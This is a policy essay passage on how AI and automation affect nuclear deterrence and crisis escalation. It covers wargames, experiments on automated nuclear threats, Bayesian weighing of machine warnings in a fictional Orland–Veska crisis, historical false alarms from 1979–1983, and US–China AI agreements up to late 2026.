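RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to explore a conventional conflict in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomously their systems could act in order to show resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

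A single exploratory game can show that something might happen, but it is weak evidence of how often. The signalling in the game would also be difficult in practice because a real opponent cannot see a software setting. Veska would have only Orland's word that its boats were now free to fire. The announcement would be a signal in Jervis's sense, and Veska might ignore it until a boat fired.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. When a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident, they also thought retaliation more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

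The second result matters when a machine sends the signal and a human reads it. These experts seem to have treated the use of AI as an aggravating factor, so governments may struggle to excuse an accident by blaming the software. The experts may have blamed the rival for delegating the decision, though the result alone doesn't establish that. The reaction may be different when an attack destroys a machine. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

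*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) reports a later simulation experiment that also points towards hesitation. Security decision-makers from across the United States became wary of overstepping and less willing to be assertive when they saw AI tools shaping the main events of a crisis. The effect did not appear when AI was absent or only helped human analysts, and it varied with participants' training. The setting was homeland security and emergency management, so the result may not carry over to a dispute between states.

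These findings are mildly reassuring because they suggest that experts would not simply obey a machine that warned of an attack. But the spiral between Orland and Veska doesn't require much trust in the machines, since officials only had to approve modest precautions against a danger they considered unlikely.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader could also use automation deliberately to make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer does not take into account whether a nuclear attack would be irrational unless someone has programmed it to, so handing it the decision commits a leader more firmly than a speech can. They tested this in Britain with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

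All participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. In one version of the threat, humans would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

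| Participants | Believed chance of nuclear use | Willingness to cross Russia's line | Feared accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
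| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

Making any explicit threat had the clearest effect. In the first study, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous warning, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing Russia's line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made participants more hostile to it and more supportive of defence spending.

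The extra effect of automation was smaller and less consistent. In the second study, the automated version omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the difference in willingness to back down was no longer significant. The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both explicit versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The MPs' average willingness moved by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, so I would not base a strategy on that difference.

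The experiments also skipped the hardest step for a real government, which is working out whether the threat is genuine. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that proving such a claim would be very difficult, because no state would show its enemy the source code, and that states would have a reason to bluff. But they argue that a threat can work without being fully believed, as long as the other side sees a reasonable chance that it is real. The full study, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction*, appeared in the journal *International Organization* in January 2026.

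The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected signs of a nuclear explosion, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets. These would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). Moscow kept the system secret for years, so it could not have deterred anyone who did not know about it. It may have been more useful for its effect on Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation would follow anyway.

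Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate. If so, the most frightened governments are the most tempted to automate, and their warning systems are also likely to be set to react early. An automatic launch order triggered by strike aircraft would be especially dangerous for Orland, where software has just advised the air force to get its bombers off the ground.

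### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A forecast can change the behaviour it describes. The idea of "synthetic foresight", which appeared in 2026 research on nuclear crises, applies this to generative AI. Planners have long used invented scenarios to prepare for surprises, without treating them as predictions. A language model can produce such scenarios continuously, with percentages and vivid images, and tired officials may start to treat them as forecasts. They may also get used to disasters they have seen simulated many times. If they then take precautions that the rival can see, the rival's system may report an approaching attack, and the rival's response will seem to confirm the original scenario.

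In one fictional example, set near Taiwan in 2028, an American system estimates an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. The admiral in charge overrules the officers who suggest that China may only be making a show of force, and US forces raise their alert level. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95%.

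The argument rests on theory and on fictional scenarios partly written with language models. The admiral defers to the machine because the story requires it, whereas the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment became more cautious when AI had done the analysis. The claim about visible precautions is more convincing, because 1983 is a partial precedent and the arithmetic works even when officials are sceptical. The models may also be biased towards escalation. Historians write more about wars than about crises that ended without one, so training text may contain many more examples of escalation than of restraint. This suspicion is reasonable but would need testing against a large set of real crises that ended peacefully.

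The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful, arguing that AI's detached analysis could help leaders understand how a situation looks to their opponent and leave more room for restraint. Before approving dispersal, Orland's president could ask the system to describe the night's events as a Veskan general would see them, including the disappearance of the bombers. Analysts can do this too, but they may worry about seeming soft on Veska, and a program could produce the description within seconds. In a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, which made routine movements less likely to look like nuclear preparations.

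Ronald Reagan did something similar without a machine's help. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. He had the authority to act on this, and his public language towards Moscow softened over the following months. A machine's account of Veska's fears would help only if the president cared about them. The account could also be wrong, since a model can write a sympathetic explanation for a government that is about to attack.

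Researchers could settle this debate by giving officials the same ambiguous crisis with a generated attack scenario, a generated account of the opponent's view, or neither, and comparing the precautions they chose. Neither side has evidence from such an experiment. The result might well depend on what officials asked the system, because the same software could produce both texts.

### Would publishing the assessment help?

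Orland's president might consider publishing the assessment, to rally allies or to show Veska that it had lost the advantage of surprise. The United States tried this before Russia invaded Ukraine. In early December 2021, The Washington Post reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022, officials said Russia was preparing a staged video of a Ukrainian attack to use as a pretext. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces crossed the border six days later.

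The disclosures did not deter Putin. They probably made false pretexts less convincing, and they helped allies agree on sanctions quickly once the invasion had proved the warnings right. Before the invasion, the allies were divided. Commercial satellite photographs let anyone check that Russian forces had gathered, so hardly anyone disputed the build-up, but French intelligence doubted that Russia would invade, partly because Russia stood to lose so much. President Zelensky complained in January that the warnings were spreading panic. When a reporter asked for evidence of the staged video, a State Department spokesman could only point to the statement he himself had just made.

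The company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to forecast the invasion, but the US government presented its warnings as the judgement of its own agencies. A machine-derived assessment would probably have met more resistance. Allies would accept the photographs but still question the inference from movement to intent, and there would be no analyst to explain it. The reluctance that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found among American experts could well be greater among foreign experts looking at somebody else's software. Orland might overcome that reluctance by publishing the system's past hits and false alarms, if it were willing to. However, an assessment based on commercial images would be easier to share than one that could expose a spy.

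American officials had a lot to lose if their 2022 warning was wrong, because allies remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Fearon's reasoning about tied hands suggests that this risk made the warning more credible. A president who can blame the software has less to lose, so the same warning would be weaker evidence of what the government believes.

Publication would affect Veska differently, because its leaders already know whether they plan to attack. If they do, they learn that Orland has noticed, and they may postpone the attack, which would make the warning look false. If they don't, they have to work out why Orland is announcing one. They could decide that its software has made a mistake, but in a crisis they might find it safer to assume that Orland is preparing an excuse to strike first, and move their launchers again.

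## How should a leader weigh a machine's warning?

When the system reports "A Veskan attack within 48 hours is likely, moderate confidence", the president of Orland has to decide how far to revise the estimated probability of an attack, and then what action the new estimate justifies. Probability theory gives a clear method for the revision if someone knows the system's error rates. Choosing an action also requires the president to judge how bad each possible mistake would be, which no sensor can measure.

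### What a warning adds

One in twenty Veskan mobilisations has ended in an attack, but an attack in any particular 48 hours is rarer. Suppose that Orland's analysts put the chance at 2% before the alert. Suppose also that the warning system catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where no attack follows. In 1,000 situations like this one, Veska attacks 20 times and the system catches 18 of those attacks. In the other 980 cases, it raises 49 false alarms. The chance that a warning is correct is therefore

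18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

The chance of an attack after a warning can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which Orland's and Veska's programs used to revise their odds. The rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a warning if an attack is coming divided by the chance of one if it is not. Here the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The odds started at 2 to 98, so even after this large increase an attack is still less likely than not. Many people would guess 90%, but that is the chance of a warning when an attack is coming.

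Now suppose that Orland intercepts an order for Veskan artillery to draw live ammunition. Such orders appear before 60% of attacks and in 20% of other cases, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the intercept is independent of the imagery, the chance of attack rises to 54 ÷ (54 + 49), or about 52%. But if the second report is instead only a language model's summary of the same satellite detections, it would have appeared in all 67 cases, including the false alarms, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 27%.

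Many sources fall between these extremes. A second source is more valuable the less likely it is to give a false alarm when the first one does. An exercise that brings launchers out of their garages, for example, may also require artillery crews to draw ammunition. If the intercepted order appears in half of the 49 false alarms instead of a fifth, its likelihood ratio falls to 1.2 and the chance of attack rises only to 31%.

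Deception can remove most of a warning's value. If Veska has learned what triggers the alarm, it might raise the false-alarm rate to 30%, which means 294 false alarms for every 18 correct warnings. A warning would then imply only about a 6% chance of attack, even though the president would receive the same sentence. Orland might notice that warnings had become almost five times as frequent, but real preparations for war could also cause such an increase, so the frequency alone would not show which was happening.

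### How likely is likely enough?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to take a precaution. It is worth taking when

probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss that the precaution would prevent.

In the earlier example, dispersing Orland's bombers cost 5 units and reduced the damage from an attack by 60 units, from 100 to 40. The threshold is therefore 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%, so the 27% warning justifies dispersal and the 6% warning does not. American analysts would call a 27% chance "unlikely", so a president who waited for the word "likely" before taking any precaution would often wait too long.

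A leader needs much more certainty to order a strike. Suppose that if Veska is about to attack, striking first reduces Orland's loss to 30, but if Veska is not, striking first starts a war in which Orland loses 80. The expected losses are as follows.

| Chance of attack | Do nothing | Disperse the bombers | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 7 | 77 |
| 27% | 27 | 16 | 67 |
| 52% | 52 | 26 | 54 |
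| 90% | 90 | 41 | 35 |

Striking first becomes a better choice than doing nothing at about 53%, but better than dispersing the bombers only at about 83%. An adviser who offers the president only a choice between striking and waiting to be hit therefore makes the strike look much better than it is. The figures are invented, but there is a real reason for the gap between the thresholds, which is that Orland can recall its bombers the next morning but cannot undo a war.

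The table leaves out how Orland's response would affect Veska. With a 27% chance of attack, dispersal remains worthwhile unless it would frighten Veska enough to push that chance above about 55%. Dispersal could also lower the risk if Veska was planning to attack only because it hoped to catch the bombers on the ground.

### Who sets the costs?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which decides how much each outcome matters. The 27% is a prediction, while the 100, 40, 5 and 80 are judgements. They argue that when machines make prediction cheaper, human judgement becomes more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

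"Prediction and Judgment", by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, argues that machines will do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. People have the advantage where data are scarce and judgements are difficult, as in strategy and command. Intelligence work has plentiful data but requires difficult judgements, so the paper recommends that people and machines do it together. Counting launchers fits this middle category. Predicting a Veskan attack is closer to strategy, because there have been few attacks to learn from.

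The distinction between prediction and judgement is useful, but it is harder to apply to a language model that gives advice. If the model writes "disperse the bombers now", it has combined a probability with some judgement of the possible harms, and the reader sees neither. The president should ask for the probability and weigh the harms with ministers and military advisers. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that an opponent facing a good prediction machine will try to change the problem. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) adds that war may deprive AI of the two things it needs most, good data and clear judgement.

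Leaders may resist putting values on disasters. An article published by the CIA describes an Israeli experiment in the 1970s with decision analysis, a method that compares options as gambles on a single scale of money or utility and so required decision-makers to state their values. A president might reasonably fear a leaked document that put a value on a city. But even if the values go unstated, any decision to disperse or wait implies some view of how bad each outcome would be.

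Some evidence suggests that the effort helps. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described how a State Department bureau used forecasting tournaments to decide how much to invest in technology for manually eradicating drug crops in Colombia. The forecasts had the most impact when they differed from the office's consensus and came with a framework for relating the numbers to things that are hard to value. A president weighing a missile warning faces the same difficulty of using a percentage to make a decision, though the decision is very different from setting a drugs budget.

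### What waiting gains and costs

Waiting is useful only if the president might learn something that would change the decision. Suppose Orland has not yet searched for the artillery order. Finding it would raise the chance of attack from 27% to 52%, which is still too low to justify a strike. Not finding it would lower the chance to 16%, which is still high enough to justify dispersal. The president should disperse the bombers either way, so there is no reason to wait for the search.

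A better check might be worth waiting for. Suppose a radar aircraft would confirm 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. If an attack is equally likely in each of the 48 hours, waiting three hours for the aircraft and dispersing only if it confirms the warning gives an expected loss of 14.8 units, compared with 15.7 for dispersing at once. If the aircraft needed twelve hours, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 17.3, and the president should disperse the bombers first and call them back if the radar finds nothing.

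### NORAD's false alarm of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, watches for missile attacks on North America. At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. One collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

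The display was convincing because it came from software written to simulate a Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before. It also appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon, so three command posts had the same picture from a single computer.

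According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. Officers checked the display against the warning sensors. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way.

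The officers could infer very little from how realistic the picture looked, because a good simulation and a real attack would look alike. The lack of satellite detections was much stronger evidence of a false alarm, since the satellites should have detected so many launches almost at once. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false.

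GAO, Congress's auditor, attributed the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning system by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. Its commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

### The alarms of June 1980

Hart and Goldwater investigated the next serious alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report to the Senate. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

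According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the count at SAC then jumped to 200, and after six minutes the display showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

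Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The American warning system compares satellite detection of the heat from a missile's engine with radar tracking of the missile itself. Few causes of false alarms would produce both signals at once.

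The fault was in equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens did not show the error because they received their data by another route. On 6 June, engineers reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

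In cost-loss terms, starting the engines was sensible. Brown explained that SAC took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers needed time to escape. Hart and Goldwater also defended the decision and stressed that many more steps stood between starting an engine and attacking the Soviet Union. Still, precautions can continue after the reason for them has gone. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

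Until then, SAC's duty officer had alerted the bomber force on any indication of an attack. SAC changed the rule so that, in most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors. The check was quick, and a fault in NORAD's message equipment could not affect the sensor data.

False indications were very common. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor data or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases went on to a conference with more senior officials, and none reached the level that would have involved the president. In one of those four, the sensors correctly detected missiles, but a Soviet submarine force had launched them for training.

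GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring about four years after the 1980 alarms. Brown had warned Carter to expect more of them, but was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts would have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. An opponent able to corrupt a warning system might create that problem.

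### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American Minuteman missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed so few missiles and because ground radars had not detected any. UPI (2019) attributes the error to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

The later Petrov checked the radars, the more a lack of detections counted against an attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that American radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did, and Soviet radars faced a similar delay because the missiles had to rise above the horizon. Suppose the radars would have detected 10% of real attacks by the time Petrov first looked. Finding no detections then would hardly reduce the odds of an attack. If they would have detected 95% by ten minutes later, still finding none would divide the original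 odds by about 20. The question was presumably settled only when no missiles arrived.

Petrov also relied on his belief that a real first strike would involve many more missiles. This was reasonable, but it would be a dangerous general rule, because an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres. The false alarm of 1979 also showed a massive attack like the one Petrov expected, so an officer who judged warnings only by size would have believed it.

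### Why good outcomes do not prove a rule

An officer who dismissed every nuclear warning without looking at the evidence would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, so these cases can't show that careful checking works better than ignoring the machine. They also can't be used to estimate how often the systems would have missed a real attack, because none took place.

A general who gives a 70% chance of victory and then loses may have been unlucky, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out, and only a long record could show whether the judgement was poor. The record of nuclear warnings contains many false alarms and no attacks, so tests have to use simulated attacks and other kinds of crisis.

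The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the safeguards deserve as much credit as officials gave them. In his view, the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had been under way or if relations had been much more tense. Officials might then have launched bombers. This is plausible because an attack is already more likely during a crisis, which makes a false warning more convincing.

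The cases support some narrower conclusions. Checking the sensors directly exposed errors that the command posts could not have found by comparing copies of the same message. Reversible precautions gave officers time to check. Both practices make sense regardless of how the cases turned out.

### Questions for the president to ask

The president should get the analysts' estimate of the risk as it stood before the alert, ideally in writing and before they see the machine's output. Hughes and colleagues warn that decision-makers could anchor on a first AI report of an imminent attack and stay alarmed even after human analysts suggest a lower risk.

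| Subject | Question | Answer in the Orland case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What did the sensors record, and when? | Fourteen objects in one satellite pass, some hours ago |
| Track record | How many similar attacks did the system catch, and how many false alarms did it raise? | Nobody has told the president |
| Independence | If the imagery report is wrong, would the other reports be wrong too? | The language model used the same detections |
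| Manipulation | What would Veska have to do to produce this warning on purpose? | Park real launchers or good dummies in the open |
| Alternatives | What else would explain the movement, and how could Orland check? | An exercise, or fear that Orland will strike first |

A good track record can go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models deteriorated over time as new data became less like their training data. The president therefore needs results from recent cases that resemble the current one.

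Independence is also easy to lose once a machine starts directing the search. If Orland responds to the first alert by sending every available satellite over one Veskan garrison, new detections will come mostly from there, and the president may mistake this for growing activity. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a biased model influences the data that analysts collect and then becomes more confident when it processes those data. Orland should also look somewhere the machine did not suggest, such as another garrison or the Veskan railway yards.

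To check an alternative explanation, analysts need to find something they would expect to see if it were true, but not if Veska were preparing to attack. If Veska is holding an exercise, its troops may have scheduled transport home. If it fears a strike, it may be hiding its launchers rather than preparing them to fire. A language model can suggest such explanations in seconds, but these are only ideas to check, and a long list of them is not evidence against an attack.

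Finally, the president can ask the advisers what they would recommend if the true probability were half or double their estimate. By the figures in the table, dispersal is the better choice at 13%, 27% and 54%. If the recommendation stays the same, the group can stop arguing about the percentage and discuss how to carry out the decision without alarming Veska.

### Building the answers into the system

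A president cannot assemble error rates in the middle of a crisis, so someone has to prepare them beforehand. In their CETaS study, Hughes and colleagues proposed several ways to do this in Britain.

Their idea of reducing a model's technical measures to a single rating has a drawback when events are rare, because accuracy can then be badly misleading. With a 2% chance of attack, Orland's warning system would be right in about 95% of cases, counting both correct warnings and correct silences. A system that never warned would be right in 98%. The president needs the share of attacks caught and the rate of false alarms as separate numbers, because the likelihood ratio can't be calculated from a single rating. The CETaS scheme would give analysts similar measures, which they should keep available to the president.

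The CETaS recommendation for layered detail could solve this. The main assessment would stay clear to non-technical readers, with a technical annex on the system's performance and limits available on request. Hughes and colleagues also recommended short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would coordinate these, drawing on the government's scientific advisers. Five minutes with an expert who knew the false-alarm rate would help Orland more than a longer explanation from the software.

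Decision-makers and their staff would also receive basic training in how AI works and how agencies test it. The Covid-19 pandemic showed the need for this kind of preparation. Britain's public inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs.

The most ambitious recommendation was a formal accreditation programme. Each AI system would have to meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency, and its known biases would be recorded. Individual organisations would then use an accredited process to test whether a system suited a particular problem. This second step is essential because software that finds launchers reliably in desert photographs may fail in a snowy forest. The study did not examine deliberate attacks on AI systems, so Orland would also need to test how the software's false-alarm rate changed when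 a team of Orland's own people tried to deceive it.

In the United States, NGA's labels and model accreditation resemble some of these proposals, although the CETaS annex would also show readers how well a system performs. Hughes and colleagues also wanted Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to issue guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling leaders that AI was involved. The UK government's 2025 explanation of uncertainty already includes analytical rigour among its criteria for confidence, and a model's error rate would fit naturally under that criterion.

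### Disputed probabilities, short deadlines and ignored warnings

Critics of this method can fairly say that nobody knows whether the initial chance of a Veskan attack is 1%, 2% or 10%. This matters because Orland's warning would raise a 1% chance to 15%, but a 10% chance to 67%. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, rejects the view that such estimates are too subjective to be useful and argues that avoiding them harms important decisions.

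Working backwards can also narrow the dispute. With a likelihood ratio of 18, the warning justifies dispersal if the initial estimate was above about 0.5%, and a strike only if it was above about 22%. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance was 1% or 10% can therefore agree to disperse the bombers and not to strike. If Veska can manipulate the system and the likelihood ratio is only 3, dispersal requires an initial estimate of about 3%. A disagreement between 2% and 5% then affects the decision, and the president should spend time on it.

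Time is the harder problem, because intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive and missiles from nearby submarines can take less. Kimball (2019) criticises the combination of short decision times and an option to retaliate before confirming an attack. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounts in his memoirs that a military assistant woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, and later corrected the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when the assistant called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980.

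A leader with only a few minutes can't work through Bayes' rule from the beginning, but governments can choose thresholds and second sources in advance, and authorise officers to take reversible precautions while they check. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that such advance decisions make automation possible, but they consider it risky when goals are clear and data are poor. Orland could therefore reasonably automate the request for a radar check, and perhaps the order for crews to go to their aircraft, but not an attack. Making the bombers and command posts harder to destroy would help more than faster software, because the president could then wait for confirmation without losing the ability to respond.

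Scepticism can also do harm. Over the 1,000 situations in the example, dispersing the bombers after every warning would cost 335 units and prevent 1,080 units of damage. A president who ignored the system because three-quarters of its warnings were false would give up a net benefit of 745 units, which in a real war would include many lives. Israel's experience in 1973 shows how serious the consequences of dismissing a warning can be.

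If Veska raised the false-alarm rate to 30%, the same policy would require 312 dispersals and cost 1,560 units, more than the damage it prevented. Orland could try to improve the software. It could also make dispersal cheaper, for instance by preparing other airfields and practising the move in peacetime. If each dispersal cost 2 units instead of 5, responding to every warning would be worthwhile again, even if Veska caused most of them.

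## What agreements and channels could reduce misreading between rivals?

The spiral between Orland and Veska began with an exercise and a precaution, and one message might have stopped it. When Orland's bombers left their base, Orland could have told Veska that its software had raised an alert and that the air force had moved the aircraft for safety. It could have added that they were unarmed. A useful agreement lets a government say this quickly and gives the other side a reason to believe it.

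The harder part of reassuring a rival is being believed. Veska's program put the chance of an attack at 14% after the bombers moved. Suppose a peaceful Orland would send the reassuring message 80% of the time, and one planning to attack would send it 60% of the time as a ruse. The message multiplies the program's odds of an attack by 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so the estimate falls only to 11%. Suppose Orland also parks the bombers in the open, far from any weapons, where Veska's satellites can see them. If a peaceful Orland would do all this 80% of the time and an attacker only 10%, the factor is 0.125 and the estimate falls from 14% to 2%.

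Once a channel exists, the absence of a message is also evidence. With the first set of figures, an attacker sends no message 40% of the time and a peaceful state 20% of the time. If no message arrives, Veska's estimate of the chance of attack should rise to roughly a quarter, even if the silence is actually due to a broken line.

### What governments have promised so far

| Text | Date | Wording or content | Force |
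|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political, not a treaty |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | Late 2025 | Calls for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |
| US–China incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" ("SI incidents" in the American text) | Political, in separate national statements |
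| Trump–Xi understanding in Shenzhen | 19 November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Oral, known from an American official |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement in Lima, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while software wrote every warning its leader read, as in Orland, where a person would order any strike but a machine supplied the reason. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include warning, but the paper did not say how much a person must do.

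The UN texts have wider support but aren't binding. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and invited states to give their views. The 2025 resolution dealt specifically with nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, voted against it, so neither can learn much from it about the other's systems. China and the Netherlands, however, endorsed a UN role and multilateral governance of military AI in November 2026, according to *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

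Washington and Beijing announced the incident channel after Xi's state visit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI" (for "super intelligence") where China writes "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

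Nobody has publicly defined an "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists stolen models, AI-enabled intrusions and market crashes as candidates. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but finds it unclear how either government would show that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A false warning inside one government's own intelligence system might not count as an incident, since nothing has escaped or broken, but it could still lead that government to send bombers into the air. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't reveal who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

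The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement and much less firmly recorded. The wording in the table comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike, which neither government has answered.

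### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". Another United Daily News (聯合新聞網) report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says both sides confirmed 27 November as the date. There seem to have been no public reports by early December that the meeting took place or was postponed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the later date reported for the dialogue suggests that the governments did not regard this conversation as the promised exchange.

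The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and to create a direct alert channel. He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between them.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, so officials who negotiate tariffs are running the AI talks. Officers who watch for missiles and intercept aircraft use other channels. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two military meetings in November, one in Washington on crisis communications and one in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress was slow, partly because US officials disagreed about it. Unless somebody connects these channels,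 a trade official could receive an alert about software that has just moved another country's bombers.

### What earlier hotlines achieved

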